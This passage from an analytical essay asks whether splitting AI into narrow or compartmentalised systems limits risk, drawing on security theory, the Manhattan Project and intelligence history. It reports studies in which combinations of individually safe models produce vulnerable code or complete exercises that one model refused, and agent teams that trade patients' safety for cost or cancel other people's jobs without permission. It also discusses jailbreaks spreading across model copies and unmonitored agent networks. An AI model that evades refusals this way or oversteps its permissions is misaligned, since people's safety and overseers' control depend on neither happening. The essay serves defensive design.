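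The method doesn't require a narrow model, but narrowness might make it easier to use. A monitor for a model that only writes software has to recognise fewer kinds of cheating than one for a general assistant, and the model's developers can more easily find similar tasks where cheating is impossible.

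## How risk returns when narrow systems are combined

Filtering, modules and careful training can at best make each narrow model safe by itself. People will still connect the models and use them together for jobs that none could do alone. Computer security researchers encountered the same problem in the 1980s, and they could show exactly how it arises because they worked with simple machines and precise definitions.

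### Secure machines that leak when connected

Armed forces wanted computers that could handle secret and public data together without letting public users learn anything secret. One proposed standard, called deducibility security, requires everything a public user sees to be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs. The user then can't rule out any sequence, including the one with no secret inputs.

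The computer scientist Daryl McCullough, whose papers on the subject include *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), found that two systems can each meet such a definition alone but fail it when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives an example with two machines, A and B. Each machine receives secret messages and sends some of its own at unpredictable times. At a public "stop" signal, each machine publicly displays whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

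Machine A reveals no secret information on its own. If it displays "odd", a public user cannot tell whether somebody sent the machine a secret message or the machine sent one itself.

Now suppose that an engineer connects the machines so that each one's secret messages go to the other. If s messages pass between them, and A receives a more from outside while B receives b more, then A displays whether a + s is odd or even and B does the same for b + s. Anyone who sees both displays can add them:

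$$(a + s) + (b + s) \equiv a + b \pmod 2$$

The two sides are both odd or both even, because 2s is always even. The messages between the machines hide a and b from someone who sees only one display, but cancel out for someone who sees both. For example, if three messages pass between the machines and none come from outside, both display "odd". If an outsider also sends one secret message to A, then A displays "even" and B displays "odd". From the mismatch, a public user can tell that somebody has entered something secret.

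No test of A or B alone would have found this leak. The leak reveals very little, but Brackin and colleagues point out that it is not hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, showed that systems with a stricter property, restrictiveness, do keep it when they are connected. Restrictiveness requires that a secret input never change the part of a machine's internal state that affects its later public behaviour. Machine B fails this test, because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes what it displays. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that a weaker property, noninterference, is preserved as long as there is no feedback. Noninterference means that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs, and no feedback means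 that no system's output leads back to its own input.

Engineers can therefore build a secure system from secure parts if they choose the right property for the parts. It is hard to see what that property would be for capabilities. A restrictive machine is safe to connect because nothing secret affects what it passes on, but people want narrow models for what they pass on. A model can score below a danger threshold on every test and still supply the one result that another model needs. Teams of AI agents also constantly send work back and forth, which creates feedback.

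### Harmless records that add up to a secret

Databases have a similar problem even when no two systems interact. In the aggregation problem, a collection of records needs more protection than any record in it. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the example of an intelligence agency's telephone book. One entry is harmless, but the whole book could reveal the agency's size and how it divides its staff. The failure of one circuit in a communications network is not secret, but a list of all failed circuits could show an attacker where the network is weakest. *Compilation* (2013), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standards for secrecy.

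Sometimes the secret is the link between two facts. An employee's name and a salary figure may both be public while the link between them is private, and a database designer can protect that link with stricter controls. The telephone book is harder to protect because no single entry is sensitive and staff need to look up numbers. Ashby and colleagues describe how difficult it is to get anyone to decide how many army units a list can contain before it becomes secret.

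Splitting AI by subject works best when the danger comes from combining capabilities. If a developer knows that two capabilities are much more dangerous together, it can refuse to enable both modules for the same customer. It is much harder to decide how many ordinary answers about one subject are too many.

### A task with three steps

An example with invented numbers shows how much protection splitting gives against someone who is free to combine systems. Suppose that a harmful task has three steps and that the best available system completes each one with probability 0.9. A general model can do all three. With narrow systems, the orchestrator also has to carry results from the first system to the second and from the second to the third, and each of these hand-offs works with probability 0.8. The chances of finishing the task are then

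$$P_{\text{general}} = 0.9^3 \approx 0.73 \qquad P_{\text{split}} = 0.9^3 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.47$$

Splitting reduces the chance by about a third. But somebody who can make n independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - P)^n$$

which rises quickly. The table also includes cases in which a developer closes one compartment, so the orchestrator has to use a substitute for that step.

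| Systems available | One try | Five tries |
|---|---|---|
| One general model | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| Three narrow systems | 47% | 96% |
| Two narrow systems and a substitute that works 80% of the time | 41% | 93% |
| Two narrow systems and a substitute that works 30% of the time | 16% | 57% |
| Two narrow systems and a substitute that works 3% of the time | 2% | 8% |

Once an attacker has had five tries, splitting the capabilities makes hardly any difference. Withholding a step helps much more, but only if the attacker has no good substitute, so a developer gains most by withholding steps that are hard to replace. Making systems awkward to connect mainly slows an attacker down, and withholding something that a textbook or an open-weight model can supply achieves very little.

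Assuming that tries are independent could overstate or understate the chance of success. A substitute that lacks an essential fact will fail however many times it tries, and failed attempts may cost money or attract attention. But an orchestrator that can check each result before moving on can retry a failed step without restarting the whole task. With five tries at every step and every hand-off, a system using even the 30% substitute would finish the task 83% of the time.

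### Combinations of models and misuse

Experiments have confirmed that models can do harm together that they do not do alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a pair of language models produced code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of cases, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model and a leading closed model together solved 8 of 14 security exercises that the first had failed and the second had refused.

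The results depended heavily on the orchestrator. When Russinovich and colleagues replaced the open-weight orchestrator with a smaller model from the same family, the smaller model, even with the stronger model's help, solved only 2 of the 21 exercises it had failed alone. They conclude that help from a stronger model amplifies an orchestrator's own ability instead of replacing it. Jones and colleagues had also found that success generally rose as either model improved.

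All of these models were general, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about narrow ones. Still, they suggest that splitting protects against people whose orchestrators are weak. That protection weakens as open-weight models improve, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A better orchestrator makes hand-offs more reliable, and if it is a general model, it can also act as a better substitute for a closed compartment. In the three-step example, raising the success rate of each hand-off from 0.8 to 0.95 and of the substitute from 0.3 to 0.6 brings the chance that a single try succeeds from 16% back up to 44%.

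A narrow model could therefore be safe when it is released and become part of a dangerous combination a year later, without changing. A developer who relies on splitting has to consider what the best freely available orchestrator could do with the model, now and for as long as the model remains in use.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Combining systems can also cause harm that nobody intends. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that all ran on the same Claude model. In the basic team, a project manager divided a programming job among eight coders, who could not message one another.

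One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it never treated anyone by mistake, the average cost would be

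$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

dollars, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. Teams tended to save money at the patients' expense. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for two less capable models.

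The second job was to recommend news articles, and the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the *smallest* gap on this job, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the same team on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. A coder working on one part of the program might never run all of it on real patient records. Even a coder that noticed the program missing sepsis cases might decide that the problem was outside its assignment. Staying within an assignment is often sensible, since people generally want agents to follow their instructions, but in a team it can mean that nobody deals with the problem.

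To test this explanation, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points. The researchers then changed the teams in several ways and repeated the analysis.

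| Change to the basic team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| A written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file in it. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious about its own part. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Combining a lead with a specification was also the most reliable change for the news recommender, though with Opus 4.6 the team still finished 8 points behind the single agent.

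The explanation is less convincing for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital with a limited budget might reasonably disagree. Every agent ran on the same general model, and a truly narrow coder that didn't know what sepsis is might be even less likely to notice that the program was endangering patients.

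### Agents that serve different people

With many narrow systems, agents will often work for different people and know different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this arrangement in 77 scenarios with up to five models. They gave each person a separate agent that could message the others, and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results in three of the four settings.

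| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible plan | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for adding code | Value of code added, compared with the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Patients calling a full clinic, with the facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

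In the first setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some other models instead cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher overall, despite the harm to the people whose jobs were affected.

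The clinic most resembles a set of compartments, because each fact about a patient could reach a different agent. When callers gave all the facts at once, the gap between the team and the coordinator was much smaller for three of the five models. For GPT-5.6-sol, it shrank from 36 percentage points to 4. But scattered information was only part of the problem. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's team failed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, yet nobody had booked the patient in time. Clear instructions about when to book raised that team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

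In the fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time to be considered in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failures unchanged, 45.5% succeeded. Letting only one lead agent place the order barely increased this rate, to 47.4%, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages increased it to 73.1%. A remedy that works for one kind of team may therefore not help another.

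Copies of the same model can also interfere with each other by making the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that shared a resource and could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, the groups averaged 6.0 jobs when the agents had identical instructions and 7.25 when each agent also received a different number. Giving all nine the *same* number made the results slightly worse, so the agents seem to have needed some difference between them to avoid making the same choice. The numbers had no effect on another of the four models.

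### General ability from a network of agents

A large enough collection of specialists could amount to a general system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility "patchwork AGI". In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no single agent in the group can produce alone. An orchestrator asks one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to write and run code that analyses the trends, then combines the results.

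The Google DeepMind researchers expect such networks to form because specialists are often cheaper to run and standard protocols now let agents find each other and exchange work. General ability might build up gradually, or it might appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not require a central orchestrator, since agents could request help from each other directly. People could also do small tasks in the network without knowing the overall purpose.

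Laboratories might not notice the change, because nobody would have trained or tested the network as a single model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions to govern an economy of AI agents, states that its own design cannot yet detect such clusters because it monitors only individual agents and pairs.

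This argument is a forecast rather than an experimental result, and part of it is out of date. When the researchers suggested that general ability might first appear in a patchwork, most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Single models have improved so much since then that a patchwork now seems less likely to come first. The argument still matters to anyone who wants to replace general models with narrow ones, because a successful ban on general models would give people a strong reason to build the network instead. That would be partly a success for Drexler, who wanted his services to cover every task between them, but a failure for anyone who hoped that splitting would keep general capability out of reach.

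### Testing combinations

The most direct defence is to test systems together before releasing them. Jones and colleagues recommend repeating these tests for as long as a model is in use, because any new release could be dangerous in combination with it. However, a developer can't test every combination, and usually can't include its competitors' unreleased models.

A developer could reduce the work by testing each new system with the strongest available open-weight orchestrator, then repeating the test with the best public substitute for the new system. If the score falls sharply, the new system performs a step that is hard to replace and should be more tightly controlled, but if the score hardly changes, withholding the system would achieve little. This would not find every dangerous combination, but it would measure how hard the new system is to replace, which mattered most in the three-step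 example.

Testing teams of agents is also expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Paliskara and colleagues note that most researchers cannot afford such experiments. If only the largest companies can test how agents interact, outsiders will have trouble checking their results.

### Tracking related requests

A company can also look for patterns across many requests, since each one may be harmless by itself. Russinovich and colleagues argue that a stricter filter on individual requests would block a lot of legitimate technical work. They recommend tracking how requests relate to each other and what the answers make possible together.

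Database designers have already tried to limit how much sensitive information a user can collect over many queries. Ashby and colleagues describe how an administrator can review logs for users who collect unusually many records, but the review usually comes too late to prevent anything, and a patient user can stay below the level that attracts attention. A stricter method, by Motro, Marks and Jajodia, records which sensitive records each user has seen and refuses any query that would take the user over a limit. It also has to recognise equivalent queries. For example, if everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a limit on listing the people in one must also apply to listing the people in the other. The method worked only for simple queries on a single table, and a question to a language model can be rephrased in far more ways.

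Users lose considerable privacy, because the company has to keep a long record of what each person asks and analyse it for signs of bad intent. Somebody who opens several accounts or uses several companies can avoid the limit unless the companies verify identities and share their records. Even then, the companies could not see what a user does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

Innocent people would also trigger most of the alarms. Suppose 10 of a company's million users are planning serious harm, and its tracking system flags 99% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 people, of whom about 10 would be dangerous. Researchers in sensitive fields would probably make up a large share of the rest, because their work involves asking many related questions. The company could ask flagged users for credentials instead of blocking them, but it would still have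 to process thousands of cases to find the few dangerous users.

### Giving one coordinator responsibility

The experiments with teams suggest that making a single agent or person responsible for the whole result can prevent accidents among systems that are trying to cooperate. It does nothing against a malicious orchestrator, who is already coordinating the systems and wants a harmful result. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a network that forms by itself may have no one in that role. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contribute to an outcome that nobody can work out who is accountable.

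Tomašev and colleagues would therefore add rules for the network. They propose keeping markets of AI agents separate from the open internet and real financial systems, with people approving the agents' outputs before they take effect outside. They combine this with safeguards on each agent, monitoring and regulation, in the hope that the layers will not all fail for the same reason. These controls would remove much of the speed that makes agents attractive, and developers who accept them may lose business to those who do not. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* raises a similar concern that safety certification could make safer agents slower and more expensive than their competitors.

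A coordinator also undoes some of the separation that made narrow systems attractive. The clinic's coordinator received every patient's calls, and the safety lead in the sepsis experiment could change every file, so anyone who took control of either would gain the same access. A developer could limit the damage by allowing the coordinator to halt work and demand checks but not to do the specialists' jobs. But the coordinator would still need to know enough about medicine, software and costs to recognise when the parts add up to something dangerous, so it would no longer be very narrow.

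## What intelligence services learned from compartments

Intelligence services have long faced the coordinator's problem among their own staff. They divide secrets so that no one person can give them all away, but someone still has to know enough to see how the parts fit together.

### Getting into a compartment

The US government protects its most sensitive information about intelligence sources and methods in a system called Sensitive Compartmented Information. A Top Secret clearance, which means investigators have judged a person trustworthy, is not enough to see it. The Department of Commerce's *Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI)* lists three further conditions: the person must have a need to know, an intelligence agency must approve the access, and the person must sign a separate nondisclosure agreement.

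Need to know means that a person's job requires the information. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this military rule as an example of least privilege. The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) lets senior intelligence officials approve a person's need to know but forbids them to delegate that authority. According to ClearanceJobs' *What is Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2014), security staff then brief the new member on the programme and its rules, which people in the trade call being "read in".

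People outside a compartment can still use some of what it produces. An older directive from the Director of Central Intelligence told agencies to distribute information at the lowest level of compartmentation that would serve the recipient, and to include details of sources and methods only where necessary. An analyst might learn that a foreign army is moving without learning who reported it. Similarly, a narrow model can answer another model's question without passing on the rest of its knowledge.

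### Groves's rule

The Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme to build an atomic bomb, applied need to know on a huge scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each man to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army organised employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. It also divided up its factory blueprints, had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and split orders for raw materials so that no supplier could easily guess their purpose.

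Ray Smith, the historian of the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, writes that only about 100 of its more than 22,000 workers would have known they were working with uranium. Gladys Owens, a former worker, came back in 2004 and asked him to show her what her job had been. Most members of Congress did not know about the atomic bomb project either. Officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944 because they needed at least $600 million for the next year and could no longer hide the cost in the Army's ordinary budget.

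Groves himself controlled contact between the project's sites. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between them without his permission. When the laboratories in Chicago and Los Alamos needed to share results, he and their directors drew up an agreement that listed which subjects their staff could discuss and who could discuss them.

Many scientists thought the policy slowed them down. The physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that it had kept the project's scientists from realising they could produce enough uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," Szilard said, adding that they had failed to put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after about a month, largely because of the policy. But Groves believed that compartments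 made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work.

Nobody can check Szilard's figure of eighteen months, because nobody can rerun the project with different rules. Richard Feynman, one of the project's youngest physicists, gives a smaller and more concrete example in *Los Alamos From Below*. He recalls taking over a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They worked nights without supervision and invented better methods.

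Feynman gives all the credit to telling the soldiers what the work was for, but other things changed too. The previous supervisor had become absorbed in experimenting with the machines and had stopped managing the group, and the soldiers later ran two or three problems at once. Still, they probably could not have improved the method so much without understanding its purpose.

### A hazard that the workers could not see

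Oak Ridge also shows how secrecy can make a workplace more dangerous. The plant's staff were learning to purify uranium-235, and they never correctly followed the instructions Los Alamos kept sending them for measuring it. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, although the Army wanted to keep the two sites' information separate. As Feynman tells it, Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. They did, and they did not know it could be dangerous.

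The Army had considered the risk. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much in one place, but it did not know that a chain reaction needs far less uranium in a water solution. Water slows neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going, and slow neutrons are much more effective. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby. Physicists at Los Alamos knew the effect of water well, but nobody had told the people planning the plant.

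Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium at Oak Ridge, and when Los Alamos sent Feynman there, he found more uranium stored on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant otherwise. The colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

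Feynman was a practised storyteller and told this story long afterwards, so some details may be unreliable, but the basic problem does not depend on them. The Army had separated the people who handled the material from those who understood it, so neither group could see the hazard by itself. Segrè discovered it only because he crossed between the two groups for another reason.

### Open discussion and spies at Los Alamos

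Los Alamos had looser rules inside its fence. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* explains that staff could read any document that would help them work more effectively, and that Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation. When Groves complained that the laboratory's weekly colloquium covered too much of the project, Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos needed this information. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes Oppenheimer's policy as an attempt at a middle ground between the complete exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's strict compartments.

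Historians now know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) compares two of them. Oscar Seborer, an electrical technician, probably knew a lot about the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators and something about the instruments for measuring tests, but had a limited view of the whole. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist, knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had played a major part in developing it. Carr and McGehee conclude that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful to the Soviet Union.

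This is good evidence that a compartment can limit what one spy gives away, although Fuchs was also better able to understand what he saw. It also shows the limits of need to know. Stricter rules inside Los Alamos might have reduced what some of the other spies learned, but Fuchs needed most of his knowledge for his job. Another physicist, Theodore Hall, was spying at the same time. Neither knew about the other, but Hall's reports confirmed and added to Fuchs's. Soviet agents also collected information from laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. Groves could decide which of his own people saw the pieces together, but not which Soviet scientists did.

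A simple calculation separates the two effects. Suppose that ten teams of ten people each know a tenth of a secret, that three coordinators know all of it, and that each person independently has a 1% chance of being a spy. The chance that there is at least one spy among the 103 people is

$$1 - 0.99^{103} \approx 0.64$$

with or without compartments. If everybody knows everything, there is therefore a 64% chance of losing the whole secret. With compartments, only 13 people know any particular tenth, so the chance of losing it is

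$$1 - 0.99^{13} \approx 0.12$$

On average, spies then take 12% of the secret instead of 64%. There is still a 3% chance that a coordinator is a spy and gives away everything. These figures are invented, but with any others, compartments would still make spying less damaging without making it less likely.

### Before 11 September 2001

Compartments can also keep information from people who need it. The 9/11 Commission called resistance to sharing information the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on every source. In one case, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other cases, an agency distributed information only through a compartmented channel, or someone asked for information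 that could not be shared.

The Commission argued that these failures had a common cause. A need-to-know rule assumes that it is "possible to know, in advance, who will need to use the information". But officials can judge who needs a report only if they know which other reports it might connect with, and compartments hide those reports. Incentives made this worse, because officials risked punishment, possibly prosecution, for sharing too much and faced no penalty for sharing too little.

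The Commission proposed ways to share information across compartments but did not recommend abolishing them. Agencies would separate the content of a report from the details of how they obtained it, and begin with the version that the most people could read. A reader who needed more could ask for it, and the network would allow or refuse the request according to set rules and record who had seen what. Agencies would keep their own databases but let others search them. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a 2004 law created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies and required steps towards sharing information about terrorism.

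With hindsight, the Commission's staff knew which few records mattered, but an analyst in 2000 would have had to notice them among a vast number of others. Wider sharing would have given analysts a better chance of making the connection, without guaranteeing that they would.

### The leaks of 2010 and 2013

Wider sharing also gives a single insider more to take. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and about 250,000 State Department cables. Manning could reach the cables because the State Department had put them on a classified military network as part of the move towards sharing after 2001. The policy therefore contributed at least to the size of the leak. But the Commission had wanted access rules and an audit trail alongside sharing, and nobody stopped Manning from copying far more than one analyst's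 job could have required.

Afterwards, the State Department cut off the military network's access to its cable database, and the military restricted the use of removable discs. In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to do more to detect insiders who might misuse classified networks.

Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of NSA documents is a weaker argument against sharing between agencies, because he was a system administrator working for a contractor. Administrators often need broad access to keep a network running, no matter how strictly an agency separates its analysts. DVIDS's *Clapper*, a report from a US military news service, quotes the director of national intelligence calling the leak the most "massive and damaging theft of intelligence in our history". The NSA responded by requiring two people for some sensitive tasks and planning to automate much of its administrators' work.

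An AI company that keeps capabilities in separate modules would have a similar weak point. Each customer might have access to only one module, but some of the engineers who run the company's servers could probably access every module.

### A rule that depends on what a person has seen

The measures introduced after 2010 mostly restricted what people could copy or monitored their work. Banks and consultancies also use a rule under which what a person has already seen limits what they may see next. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) expressed this rule mathematically. Its example is a financial analyst who advises companies and sees their confidential plans. The analyst may advise an oil company and a bank, but not two competing oil companies.

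Brewer and Nash put all the files on one company into a dataset and all the datasets of competing companies into a group. If S is the set of datasets that a person has already opened, and G is the group that contains dataset d, the person may open d only if

$$S \cap G \subseteq \{d\}$$

In words, the person must not have opened any *other* dataset in that group. The table shows a new analyst's four requests in order.

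| Request | Already opened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | Nothing | Allowed |
| Bank A | Oil Company A | Allowed, because a bank does not compete with an oil company |
| Oil Company B | Oil Company A, Bank A | Refused |
| Oil Company A again | Oil Company A, Bank A | Allowed |

If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the computer would have blocked Oil Company A's file instead. Neither file is off limits in itself, so a fixed list of permissions can't enforce the rule without taking away the analyst's choice between them. The computer has to record which files each person has opened. A firm that advises five competing car companies also needs at least five analysts.

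Information can still leak through a third company. Suppose that one analyst works on Oil Company A and Bank A, and another on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that people may write to one company's dataset only if they cannot read another company's confidential files.

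In *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy* (1992), Ravi Sandhu objected that this writing rule would stop anyone with two clients from writing anything. He wanted to apply the rule to each running program instead of each person. An analyst could then use one program for the bank and another for the oil company, and a malicious program could not carry information between them. Sandhu accepted that this would not stop two dishonest analysts from telephoning each other, but argued that no computer system could.

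An AI developer could use the same rule for two modules that are too dangerous to enable together. A customer could choose either one but could not then use the other. The developer would have to record choices by customer rather than by session, because otherwise someone could get the second module by opening a new chat. Two customers could still cooperate, as Sandhu's analysts could.

### How far models resemble people

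Memory is the difference that favours models most. An analyst who has read Oil Company A's plans cannot forget them on request. A model normally starts a new session with no memory of the last one, unless the company saves notes from the conversation or trains the model on it. Five sessions of one model could therefore advise five competing car companies, where Brewer and Nash needed five people. Sandhu's distinction between a person and a running program fits well here, because the customer corresponds to the person and the session to the program.

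But forgetting also makes a pattern of odd requests harder to notice. A worker who gets several may become suspicious and tell someone, while a model that receives each request in a fresh session can't connect them. Unless the developer also keeps records, only the customer has all the answers and can see what they add up to.

Compartments for people also rely on the threat of punishment. Fuchs spent nearly a decade in prison, and people with access to compartmented information sign agreements that state the consequences of talking. The same threat may deter a person who wants to misuse a model. It is much less clear that punishment could deter a misaligned model, so a developer worried about misalignment would have to rely on other measures, such as removing capabilities or monitoring the model's behavior.

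Compartments would protect AI models less well than they protected Los Alamos, because models can be copied. Seborer could pass on only what he had learned or managed to take, and the Soviet Union still needed experts to use it. Somebody who steals a model's parameters gets a working system and can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Copying also undermines the spy calculation's assumption that each person is a separate risk. Suppose a company replaces the ten teams with ten copies of one general model and tells each to discuss only its own tenth of the work. A jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, so an attacker could get every part of the secret for little more effort than the first. If the ten models have different parameters and each lacks the other nine subjects, breaking into one gives the attacker only that model's part. Compartments therefore limit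 the damage of one breach much better when capabilities are removed than when they are withheld.

Groves could slow the exchange of ideas by controlling who travelled, and even a careless scientist could talk to only a few people a day. Models can pass each other pages of text in seconds, so a boundary that only makes communication inconvenient will not delay them for long. But their messages usually pass through software that can record every word, so an AI company could keep a much more complete audit trail than the Commission could have kept, provided that the models run on the company's own servers and it has some way to review so many messages.

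The people at Oak Ridge also differed from narrow models in that they lacked facts, not general ability. Once Feynman had explained neutrons, the engineers could do their own calculations. The closest AI equivalent is a general model with some subjects filtered out of its training data, which may also be able to use a missing fact once it is supplied. A model that only predicts protein structures could not, because it cannot read an explanation. An attacker would therefore find it harder to teach the model something new, but its developers could not warn it about a hazard either. Hiding hazards from those inside a compartment may therefore be more dangerous with narrow models. Their developers would need someone like Segrè, who understands the hazard and can inspect each part of the work, and could not count on the models to detect hazards themselves.

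The Manhattan Project's compartments also depended on Groves's power over everyone in them. He knew what the pieces were for, and he could decide who exchanged what information, at least among people who obeyed him. A company that uses its narrow models only for its own projects could have similar control. A company that sells access to its models has much less, because its customers decide how to combine the models' answers and may not tell it what they are building.

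## The economic pull towards general models

Most companies that sell access to AI sell general models, even though each customer uses only a few of a model's skills. They do so mainly because one broad model is usually cheaper to build and maintain than many narrow ones, and it suits more customers.

### Costs, transfer and customers

Training is a fixed cost, which a company pays once however many requests the model answers. Running the model costs a little more with each request. If training costs F, and the model answers n requests that cost c each to run, the average cost of a request is

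$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

Suppose a general model costs $500 million to train and 1 cent per request to run. If it answers 100 billion requests on all subjects, the average cost per request is 1.5 cents, including 0.5 cents for training. A specialist might cost a tenth as much to train and a fifth as much to run, but it can answer requests in only one domain.

| Requests in the specialist's domain | Training cost per request | Running cost per request | Total |
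|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5 cents | 0.2 cents | 5.2 cents |
| 3.8 billion | 1.3 cents | 0.2 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 10 billion | 0.5 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.7 cents |

With these invented figures, the specialist is cheaper only if its domain attracts more than about 3.8 billion requests, which programming might do but marine biology probably would not. If a company can instead fine-tune an existing general model for $100,000 and save half a cent per request, it recovers the money after 20 million requests. The cheapest specialist is therefore often a modified general model. Removable modules such as GRAM would make it cheaper to offer several versions of a model, since GRAM needed one training run where filtering needed five, but those versions would still share a general core.

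Skills can also transfer between domains. Broad training can act as a curriculum for harder skills, and it sometimes produces abilities that developers did not plan. Anthropic tested its most capable general models, the Mythos class, on a step in designing the viruses that deliver gene therapies: predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The models did better than models built specifically for proteins, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. Anthropic sells the models it tested, and it notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Still, a developer whose general model gains biology skills from broad training has less reason to build a separate biology model. The developer also has a new safety problem, because those skills are dual-use.

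A single product is also simpler to maintain. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by 9 November. A company that trained a separate model for each of 16 capability profiles would have needed 48 training runs to keep up with those three versions, and would have had to test all 48 models.

Finally, many jobs require knowledge of several domains. Writing the sepsis program in the experiment with teams of agents took some knowledge of medicine, costs and software. A customer who bought three narrow models for that job would also have to connect them and know in advance which three to buy. The 9/11 Commission similarly objected that need-to-know rules assume it is possible to know in advance who will need the information.

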